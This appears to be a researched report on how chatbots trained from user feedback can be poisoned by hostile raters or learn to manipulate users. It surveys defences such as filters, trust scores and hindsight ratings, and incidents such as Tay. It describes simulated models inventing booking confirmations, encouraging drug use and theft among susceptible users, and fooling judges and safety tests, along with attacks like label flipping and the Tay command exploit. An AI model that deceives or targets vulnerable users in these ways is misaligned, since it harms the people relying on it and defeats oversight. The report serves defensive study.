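Filtering gained 1.3 percentage points, while switching to paid workers gained 8.1, even though there were about four times as many user ratings as paid labels. The comparison somewhat favours the paid workers because other paid workers labelled the test examples. Still, most of the gap between users and paid workers did not come from people this filter could identify as hostile or careless.

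The way Meta used the ratings mattered more than the filter. Training a smaller version of the chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no significant gain. The smaller version did better when Meta first trained a reward model on the ratings, then used it to label many more of the chatbot's answers. People judged 94.4% of answers from the final model, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, up from 85.3% for the original. The final model's reward model also learned from paid workers' labels and safety data, so this improvement does not show that filtered user feedback alone would have been enough.

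### Hostile users who are consistent

A user who always lies is informative, because the developer can reverse everything they report. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, used this idea to handle tests in which 90% of users were hostile. The method comes from essay grading, where statisticians correct for differences in examiners' strictness, called rater effects.

Several users label each message, and a statistical technique called latent class analysis sorts the messages into two groups. It also estimates how often each user answers "safe" in each group. If one honest user marks a message safe and four consistent liars mark it unsafe, a majority vote wrongly labels it unsafe. But if the five users' other labels show that the four always answer the opposite of the fifth, all five labels support the same conclusion.

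The labels alone are not enough to tell which side is lying, because they would fit equally well if every "safe" message were actually unsafe and vice versa. Ilagan resolves this by assuming that the larger group of messages is the safe one, reasoning that a decent chatbot produces safe messages more than half the time.

In the simulations, 50 users labelled 200 messages, with five users per message. The method was highly accurate when 90% of users were hostile and gave the wrong label 95% of the time. It did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote, when the same share of users chose 95% of their labels at random. Reversing the hostile users' labels makes 95% of them correct, whereas the random users' labels are correct 52.5% of the time and so contain little information for any correction to recover.

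An attacker who knew about the method would therefore avoid lying all the time, and could instead answer at random or lie about only one subject. The method also requires each user to label 20 messages, when four each would be enough to label all 200 once. Users must also read messages from other people's conversations, which raises privacy problems. Ilagan did not compare the method directly with Meta's filters.

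### Trust scores in newer training methods

Newer methods estimate how far to trust each person while the model is being trained. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, worked with simulated robots that learn from people's comparisons of their movements. Their model of a rater's choice is

$$P(\text{rater }k\text{ prefers }A\text{ to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(R_A-R_B)}}$$

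where *R* is the quality the system is trying to learn and α<sub>k</sub> is its trust in rater *k*. Training adjusts both at once. Trust rises for raters who agree with the system's current view of quality, moves towards zero for random ones, and becomes negative for those who consistently say the opposite, which reverses their votes. Unlike Ilagan's method, this one does not need several people to rate the same item.

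The formula gives the same probabilities if every *R* and every α changes sign. The system could therefore conclude that the honest raters are hostile and learn to do the opposite of what they want. To prevent this, Hosseini and colleagues give all raters equal weight at the start and assume that reliable raters outnumber hostile ones. When that assumption held, their method found the correct direction in about 99% of synthetic tests. However, an attacker with enough fake identities could outnumber the reliable raters.

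Researchers have developed similar methods for language models. Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the quality of items and the reliability of workers together from pairwise comparisons. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between inferring the true preference and updating each annotator's reliability. It assumes that a true preference exists, which is reasonable for factual questions but less so for matters of taste, such as the tone of a condolence letter. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison instead of each person, and relies on most comparisons being reliable.

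Methods that track individual users need enough ratings from each account to estimate its reliability, but many people rate only a few answers. These methods also require ratings to be linked by account, so a provider that removes user IDs would have to replace them with pseudonyms.

### Limiting influence without identifying attackers

Some defences work without identifying hostile users. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate how much reversing each comparison's label could change the training update. In the simplified models they analyse, this amount depends on how different the two answers are and not on which one the label favours, so an attacker can't change it by reversing the label. The method then removes the *K* comparisons with the greatest potential effect, where *K* is the largest number of reversed labels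 the developer expects. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons and reversed 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker reversed the most influential comparisons, the difference was 0.155 without a defence, 0.064 with the softer version and 0.018 with removal.

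A more targeted attack was much harder to stop. With an added penalty for moving away from the starting model, removal reduced the difference only from 0.130 to 0.118. The method also discards honest comparisons between very different answers, which may teach the model the most. When the attack was small, this loss could outweigh the benefit. Setting *K* too high discards more honest data than necessary, and setting it too low invalidates the mathematical guarantee.

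### Language models as judges of the data

A developer can also ask other models whether a label looks right. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training Llama3-8B on cleaned versions of four public datasets. One method, the committee, rejected a label when a majority of six reward models disagreed with it. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained model's answers.

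| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judges, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Committee votes, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee votes, flip the label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the comparisons the committee rejected improved the score on all four collections. Flipping their labels instead made the model worse on three of them. This seems to contradict Ilagan's advice to make use of liars, but flipping helps only when the label is what's wrong, and many rejected comparisons had no right answer. When Yeh and Li examined 50 rejected items from HelpSteer2, they found many vague or incomplete prompts, such as one that asked for product descriptions without giving any details of the products. In other collections, both answers might be harmful.

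A committee did better than the single judge, GPT-4o, partly because its votes tended to split in close cases where both answers were harmful, making it more likely to discard the pair. GPT-4o had to choose one answer even in these cases, and it kept the pair about half the time.

These collections contained ordinary noise instead of a planned attack. They had no answer key, so Yeh and Li could not measure how many good labels each method removed. They measured success with another reward model, which may have the same preferences as the committee. Like SLIFT's sorting, a judge may also reject a true correction that it doesn't recognize. Filtering with a judge can also backfire if the system learns forms of manipulation that the judge misses, as simulations with artificial users have shown.

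Other evidence suggests that a determined attacker can get past filters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots, vote on pairs of anonymous answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attempts to raise one model's rank. Checks for repetitive voting are effective against an attacker who always votes for a tie when the promoted model isn't involved. But when the votes were less obvious, the promoted model still rose more than six places after filtering based on the models' usual win rates. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes attacks on models that process images, in which the attacker alters the pictures but leaves the preference labels unchanged. Filters did poorly at separating the altered pictures from clean ones.

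### Checking feedback against a trusted set

The filters in SafetyMix had no fixed point of reference, since hostile users had helped to train the models that checked them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, compare each item with a small set of examples whose labels the developer trusts. They estimate how the model's loss on the trusted set, a measure of its error, would change if the item had slightly more weight in training:

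$$I(d)=-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(d)$$

The gradient ∇ℓ(*d*) describes how training on the item *d* changes the model's weights, and ∇*L* describes how training on the trusted set changes them. *H* adjusts for how sensitive the training loss is to changes in each direction. If the item and the trusted set move the weights in opposite directions, *I* is positive and the item probably makes the model worse on the trusted examples. The method avoids retraining the model without each item, which would take far too much computation.

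In one test, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH and reversed about 4% of the labels so that they favoured flattering answers. Their method scored how harmful each label was, using a trusted set of 171 comparisons in which the better answer was helpful without flattery. Given one reversed and one untouched label chosen at random, it scored the reversed one as more harmful 71% of the time, compared with about 60% for the other scoring methods and 50% for guessing. At the same rate of false alarms, it found 14.8 percentage points more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did. When the reversed labels favoured long answers instead, it ranked the pair correctly 80% of the time, and trusted sets of only 50 examples still worked well.

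Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original data, without reversing any labels. People checked the 100 comparisons that looked most harmful and found that 47 were mislabelled, 38 were correct and 15 were ties. In a random sample of 100, 13 were mislabelled. Deleting all the suspicious comparisons would have removed many correct labels too, so a list like this is more useful for choosing which labels to check than for removing them automatically.

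The trusted set has to resemble the feedback it checks. When Min and colleagues used examples from another collection, the method's success in the length test fell from 80% to 62%. A set without any medical questions would probably reveal little about a false dose, and one with an outdated dose would probably make the nurse's correction look harmful. A developer therefore needs to know in advance which subjects an attacker might choose, and to keep the set's answers current.

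Min and colleagues scored items one at a time, but the estimates can be added together. A developer could total them for each account or batch, and so notice a thousand ratings that each do slight harm in the same direction. Most of the computing happens once and takes about 11 hours for 100,000 comparisons. The scoring then takes about a minute and a half.

### Honest people whose answers look like attacks

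Filters that rely on agreement tend to remove people who disagree. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of finding careless or dishonest annotators. They needed data in which the spammers had already been identified by other means, and only two of the 22 data sets they considered were suitable. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated the harmfulness of 350 items were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 people who answered a survey about online work were spammers.

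Removing only the 2–4% of people with the lowest scores gave the best results, even though 15–19% were spammers. Removing more than 5% moved the average rating further from the genuine annotators' average with every method. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone.

The filters failed because they were designed on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the actual spammers answered much like everyone else, and the few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always clicks the most common answer agrees with the majority fairly often, so two of the three methods tended to keep such people and remove those who honestly disagreed. These spammers wanted to finish paid work quickly, and people who want to change a chatbot may behave differently.

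Yeh and Li got the best results from two of their methods by removing 20–30% of the data, though the results varied between datasets. They removed comparisons rather than people, and they measured whether the trained model improved, whereas Fleisig and colleagues measured whether the data still represented what people thought. These measures can disagree, because a model can score better on average even after a filter has removed a minority's views.

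Filtering can also change what a model learns to treat as harmful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators tended to judge content more harmful, so removing the others made the ratings stricter. Demographic and psychological differences explained almost none of the inconsistency. The study leaves open whether the filtered data would train a better reward model.

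Researchers who have checked dissenting labels directly have found many of them reasonable. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined a sample of posts, including some labelled for sexism, on which a minority of annotators had disagreed with the rest. Most of the disagreements were valid opinions. For example, calling women delicate and deserving of care can seem kind to one reader and sexist to another.

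How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the developer's judgment, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who represent the public and have a right to decide. Removing raters who disagree with the developer makes sense if their role is to extend its judgment, but defeats the purpose if they represent the public. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they had not filtered workers by agreement, though they banned a few whose data were very poor. Another well-known project that year did filter by agreement.

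One response is to model disagreement between groups instead of treating it as error. *NUTMEG* (2025) separates spam from differences of opinion that are systematic within a group. In simulations, it recovered the right label for both a majority and a minority with only a quarter as much data, and it estimated annotators' competence equally well for both. It had trouble when too few members of the minority rated an item, which will often happen with a chatbot's ratings. A hostile group whose accounts all repeat the same falsehood also disagrees systematically with everyone else, so the method could mistake it for a genuine minority unless the developer can independently identify its members.

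## Simulations in which the system learns to manipulate its users

Feedback gaming can happen without an attacker or anyone else planning it, because training favours whatever raises approval, including misleading the person who gives it. When a system falsely tells a customer that a booking is confirmed, and the customer believes it and rates the reply well, training on that rating makes the system more likely to give another false confirmation.

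The defences against poisoning do little here. There is no hostile account to remove. Capping each user's influence does not help when a thousand misled customers each press thumbs-up once, and neither does taking the median of their ratings, which is also favourable. A filter that removes ratings that disagree with the rest would keep all of theirs and might drop the rating from the one customer who phoned the restaurant first.

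### The simulated users and the training cycle

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to study how a system learns manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that was already safety-trained. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 128,000 opening situations in four settings, with users such as a customer who wants a flight or a smoker who is trying to quit but thinking of giving up.

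Another language model played the user and rated each of the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations supplied ten of each. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, generated new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They then examined the highest-rated version, because a developer would probably release that one.

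| Setting | Opening situations | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Bookings that fail | 12,800 | Apparent success | To hide the failure |
| Advice on risky acts | 25,600 | Any answer, once the user had gone ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
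| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking a little heroin before a food critic's visit, and the model called it a great idea. It helped a pharmacist with a gambling habit plan how to steal medication without anyone noticing. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of the anti-rejection drug would not make much difference.

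In the booking conversations, the software returned an error that only the chatbot could see, often with an instruction not to give the user false information. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it mentioned the error. The trained model sometimes invented a confirmation, sometimes continued as if there had been no error, and sometimes suggested that the trip might not be a good idea.

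Some of what the model learned carried over to other tasks. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained only on the advice conversations also consistently lied about failed bookings.

### Targeting the susceptible few

In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible for bookings, where no user can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would rate honest advice higher. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. Susceptible users approved only when the chatbot supported their harmful wish, and the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot could see notes about each user, like those in a memory feature, and these notes described the susceptible users as easily led or dependent on the chatbot.

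Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still treating the rest properly. In one example, a restaurant owner had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model praised him for facing the problem and offered to help him find its causes when the notes described him as open to criticism, but told him to shout more often when they described him as trusting the chatbot completely.

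An example with invented ratings shows why training leads to this result. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and caution 8.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rating with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Cautions everyone | 7.92 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 8.02 |

Targeting gives the highest average rating, but only 0.1 higher than cautioning everyone. Among susceptible users the rating rises from 4 to 9, so the training signal in their conversations is strong. Williams and colleagues found little sign that the effect weakened as the share of susceptible users fell. As in the experiments with hostile votes, feedback from everyone else did not cancel the effect, because the model could tell the other users apart from the susceptible ones.

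The model could also learn whom to target from notes that described no weakness. In follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible, and the researchers varied the clue that distinguished them. The model learned to target users who liked red and spare those who liked blue, and it did so faster than when the notes called people gullible. Without notes, it could use differences in how people wrote. When the opening messages were also identical, it had to rely on the user's next reply and made more mistakes. In that case, 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

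With the invented ratings above, encouraging a user scores higher on average, even counting such mistakes, whenever the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds about 55%. A model that cannot be sure who is susceptible will therefore harm some people who never rewarded the behaviour.

The result resembles a backdoor whose trigger is a personality trait, except that no attacker planted it. It also makes it less reassuring that a memory feature affects only one account, because weights shared across all accounts determine how the model responds to each person's notes. Using paid annotators offers some protection, because a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its response and can exploit only weaknesses that most people share.

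### What average scores and standard tests missed

If 2% of users receive harmful answers, a developer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no harmful answers. Satisfaction figures don't help either, because the users who receive harmful answers are pleased with them.

Williams and colleagues also ran three public tests on the trained models. Higher scores are worse in all three. The first measures how much a model's quiz answers change when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its comments on a poem or an argument change when the user says, for example, that they like it. In the third, the model completes each unfinished sentence 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion.

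| Model | Flattery in quiz answers | Flattery in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that lied about bookings had exactly the same scores as the original, and the model that gave dangerous advice did slightly better. The tests contain no failed bookings or notes about dependent users, which were the conditions in which the models misbehaved. A release check could include such conditions, but only someone with access to the training conversations would know which ones to include, and outside testers usually lack that access.

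Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write out its reasons before answering, which it had not done during training. It occasionally wrote that it was exploiting the user's weakness, but much more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. The model recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, typically reasoning that the doctors were wrong. A monitor that searches the model's reasoning for an admitted plan to manipulate would miss most of these cases, although one that judges the advice itself could catch them.

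### Safety data and a judge that removes conversations

Williams and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training, drawn from two public collections of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But the therapy model's test scores improved a great deal, to 0.06 and 0.24 for flattery and 0.04 for toxicity. It looked safer than the original model on these tests but still encouraged users to harm themselves. The safety examples apparently taught it to behave well on prompts like those in the tests, without changing what it had learned about susceptible users.

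The other remedy was a form of curated training in which a judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the update. The researchers tried several versions, including one that gave the judge written principles, one that had it grade harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Most reduced the harm in some settings, but none worked well in all of them.

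In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. When a film festival's ticket system failed, the version trained with the judge told a user who had wondered about the subtitles that several subtitled films could be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. Every statement is defensible, but the user never finds out that the system failed, whereas someone given a false confirmation would find out on arrival.

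The judge had access to the error message, and Williams and colleagues had instructed it to count hiding errors as deception, but it still let through many answers that hid the error. It made similar mistakes with the advice conversations, where the manipulation often consisted of leaving something out.

The failure in the therapy and political settings had a different cause. There the judge did remove most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Users probably still gave higher ratings to the worse of the remaining answers. Suppose the judge removes every answer that recommends smoking. A lorry driver who smokes to stay awake may still prefer "your doctor doesn't understand your job" to advice on quitting. Training on that preference makes the model a little more indulgent, and each further round adds to the effect. One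 model trained with a judge did end up telling a lorry driver that smoking was necessary for the work. If this explanation is right, a developer would have to remove the worst examples and also check which of two acceptable answers users consistently prefer.

In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024), one of the study's two lead authors, compares blocking manipulation to whack-a-mole. As long as manipulation earns approval, a chatbot blocked from using one form still has an incentive to find another that the judge does not recognize. A listener suggested training a model to identify susceptible users and excluding their ratings. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the chatbot's reasoning sometimes named the traits that made a user susceptible, but had not tested it. Excluding these ratings would not solve the booking problem, where every user can be deceived.

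### How far the simulation resembles real use

Several features of the simulation make manipulation easier to learn than it would be in practice. The booking tool always failed. Users who took the risky step always had a good experience, at least at first, and the susceptible users never regretted their approval. Every conversation came from the setting under study, whereas a commercial chatbot also learns from questions about recipes and spreadsheets. No real people gave ratings because, as Williams and colleagues explain, repeatedly releasing such models to the public would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

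The researchers' main defence is the 2% result. The simulated ratings don't have to resemble most people's if the model can learn to target a small minority who do rate this way. This answers the objection that few people would thank a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, and answers it well, but it doesn't establish how often such targeting would occur. The researchers tested the minority case only in the therapy setting, with users whose behaviour was perfectly consistent. They acknowledge that measuring the frequency would require experiments in real use.

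Model size matters less than one might expect within the range tested. Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and conclude that a variety of safety-trained models can learn to exploit feedback. All of these models are small by 2026 standards. A more capable model might recognize susceptible users from subtler clues, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they extended conversations to as many as ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase much.

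There is some evidence from outside the simulation. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which preference tuning led models to mislead real people who were checking their answers to factual and coding questions. Milder feedback gaming has also appeared in commercial products, including an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering and a coding model at Cursor that exploited gaps in its reward.

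### Dark patterns in released chatbots

Tests of released chatbots can show how often they use dark patterns, but not why. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern and gave them to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three of the tested models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged all the answers, and human experts reviewed the judgments.

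| Behaviour | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it | 79% | 52% and 94% |
| Fostering a false sense of friendship to keep the user | 77% | 41% and 97% |
| Producing harmful content | 55% | 15% and 86% |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 1% and 76% |
| Favouring its developer's products | 29% | 1% and 64% |
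| Dishonestly reinforcing the user's opinions | 13% | 1% and 32% |

The average over all six was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 61% (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B). The prompts were written to provoke the behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary answers are manipulative. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The category for harmful content includes requested help with crimes, which isn't a dark pattern in the sense of steering someone into a choice. The judges were not entirely neutral, since the Gemini judge found less favouritism in Gemini's answers than the other two judges did.

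Models from the same developer had similar rates, which Kran and colleagues take as a sign that company policy and training make a difference. But the benchmark cannot separate the effect of user ratings from other causes. A chatbot may favour its developer's products because of its training text, and it may act like a friend because the developer designed it that way. A friendly manner can also reduce accuracy, even without a feedback loop. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer, without any user ratings, gave wrong answers more often, by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and 11.0 points on prompts in which the user stated a belief.

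Tests that use single prompts also miss manipulation that develops over a conversation, such as steering someone away from a booking. *CogManip* (2026) is a benchmark for manipulation over several turns. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also measures the effect on people. Its experiments in the United States, Britain and India cover public policy, finance and health, and they record both how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether participants' beliefs and decisions change. Both measures matter because a model can try to manipulate people often but seldom succeed, or try rarely but do great harm to the few it influences. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied how users perceive manipulative behaviour, grouping it by whether it affects what people believe, how long they stay or what they choose. Users' perceptions limit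 what ratings can correct, because people cannot mark down a tactic they do not notice.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

A more direct remedy is to change when people give their approval. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately is rating their prediction of how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

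Their main experiment used a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers, chose between pairs of conversations and simulated the outcomes. The researchers scored the real benefit to the customer as follows:

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if they buy nothing}\\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks what they need}\\ \dfrac{\text{lowest suitable price}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if it meets their need}\end{cases}$$

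A customer who pays $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 gets a score of 0.8. When the assistant learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit fell below zero. For instance, it told a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution that two of the three models had it, when none did. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings said that none had it.

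Hindsight helps because the assistant's claims do not affect the simulated outcome. Falsely calling a television 8K may persuade the customer to buy it, but the customer still finds in the simulation that it lacks the feature. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can get some details wrong, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

They then tested both assistants on 200 real people, who rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

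| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Later rating | Real benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Customers of the other assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. This is stronger evidence than a purely simulated result because real people were misled and regretted their decisions. However, the ratings used in training still came from a language model.

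Training on immediate ratings also made behaviour worse outside shopping. On a test of flattery, the share of answers that gave in to the user's preference rose from 68.5% to 70.0% after this training, but fell to 66.7% after training with hindsight. These changes are small, but the hindsight version also did better on tests of invented facts and privacy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on immediate approval systematically made models more indifferent to the truth, but it isn't an independent replication because it used models from the same project. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a related problem, in which models that competed for an audience developed misaligned behaviour.

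Hindsight works well for a television, whose resolution is easy to check. Simulating several years in the life of someone who gives up trying to quit smoking is harder, and Liang and colleagues say that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate methods. They also did not test hindsight on the therapy conversations or on targeted minorities. It should help in the booking setting, since a simulated evening at the restaurant would reveal that there was no table. It would be less effective against a chatbot that talks people out of going, because someone who stays at home may never learn what they missed. The shopping study has the same gap, because people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating.

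### Recommenders that change what people want

A person's later reflection is also unreliable if the system has changed their preferences in the meantime. Recommender-system researchers raised this problem before chatbots became common. A recommender can get more clicks by learning what someone likes or by making that person's tastes easier to satisfy.

Suppose a viewer with varied interests clicks on 30 of every 100 videos that suit them. If the system first shows 20 provocative political videos, the viewer clicks on only two but is gradually drawn into the subject. The viewer then clicks on 60% of the remaining 80 videos, or 48, for a total of 50. A system that maximizes the next click would never begin with the provocative videos, but one that maximizes clicks over the whole period would. Long-term engagement is therefore not a safe substitute for immediate approval. Hindsight ratings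 also take later results into account, but they measure whether the advice served the purpose the person had at the start.

Williams and colleagues cite two studies that found such incentives in recommenders, one by Carroll and others in 2022 and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans in 2023. Williams and colleagues distinguish this from the feedback gaming they saw in their own chatbots, which exploited faults in the way people already give approval. A system that engages in what other researchers call feedback tampering changes the people themselves in a deeper and more lasting way. A customer who discovers a false booking can still complain, because they still want the table, but a viewer whose tastes have shifted may sincerely report being satisfied, both immediately and a year later. The 2022 study proposed estimating such shifts and penalizing the recommender for causing them.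 This requires a developer to decide which changes count as manipulation, since people's tastes also change when they discover something they are glad to have found.

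## Records of deployed systems that learned from users

Laboratory attacks and simulations can show that a learning method is vulnerable, but not how often it fails in a deployed service. Evidence about deployed services comes from a handful of public incidents and from companies' accounts of their own systems. Some of this evidence is detailed, but nearly all of it omits the data an outsider would need to check the explanation given.

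### Tay and the "repeat after me" command

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging services. It imitated the speech of a young American woman, and Microsoft aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quoted the company's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Within hours Tay had praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours before Microsoft took it offline.

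Microsoft's explanations shifted over the next two days. Its first statement described the abuse as a side effect of learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that a spokesperson also blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologized in a blog post. He wrote that Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested Tay, but that a coordinated attack had exploited a "specific vulnerability". The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) pointed out that Microsoft did not explain what the vulnerability was.

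How much Tay learned from its attackers is unclear, because one of its functions could produce abuse without any learning. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever the user wrote next. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the timeline from tweets and posts on the message board 4chan. Board members started discussing Tay at 11:00 on launch day and spent hours provoking it, with little effect on its behaviour. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the command by accident, and five minutes later somebody on 4chan posted instructions for using it.

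The blog's author first wrote that Tay had absorbed the repeated phrases and reused them in later conversations, but withdrew the claim the same day after looking for examples of reuse and finding none. If Tay only repeated the phrases, the incident resembles one from the year before, which Ingram also describes. Coca-Cola had set up a bot to retweet messages from fans, and the publisher Gawker got it to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*.

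Some of Tay's offensive tweets were not replies to the command. In the one example the blog found, Tay answered a question about the comedian Ricky Gervais by linking him to Hitler and atheism. The blog's author, who had no access to the code, thought Tay had assembled the sentence from a large stock of text. Even if so, the text could have come from that day's users or from material Microsoft collected before the launch. An anonymous commenter on the blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version, called Tay a search engine. A program that retrieves and recombines stored posts could change its replies as soon as someone added new posts, without any training in the usual sense.

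To find out whether users had taught Tay anything, Microsoft could have compared its replies to harmless questions before and after the attack. Outsiders could not do this reliably because Microsoft had deleted many of the tweets, and the surviving screenshots often left out the message that Tay was answering.

Reference works nevertheless treat it as settled that Tay learned from its users. *Case Studies Page*, an early version of a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by Microsoft and the research organization MITRE, lists Tay as a case of poisoned training data, citing only Microsoft's apology and a magazine article. A later version, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, adds that the command skewed Tay's data and that Tay then used the offensive language unprompted with innocent users. Microsoft may have told MITRE more than it told the public, but neither entry describes any logs or tests. The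 public evidence shows only that a group of strangers took control of much of Tay's output in under six hours. The remedies an AI expert suggested at the time, such as a list of banned words or human moderation for the first few days, would have helped whether or not Tay was learning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure did not involve hostile users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and within days withdrew the new version because it flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account. ("Sycophancy" is the usual technical word for a model's flattery and excessive agreement.)

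OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers, then tunes it with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

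A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a second signal, such as users' ratings, scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the second signal has 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight towards pleasing the user could therefore pass separate tests and still cause flattery when combined.

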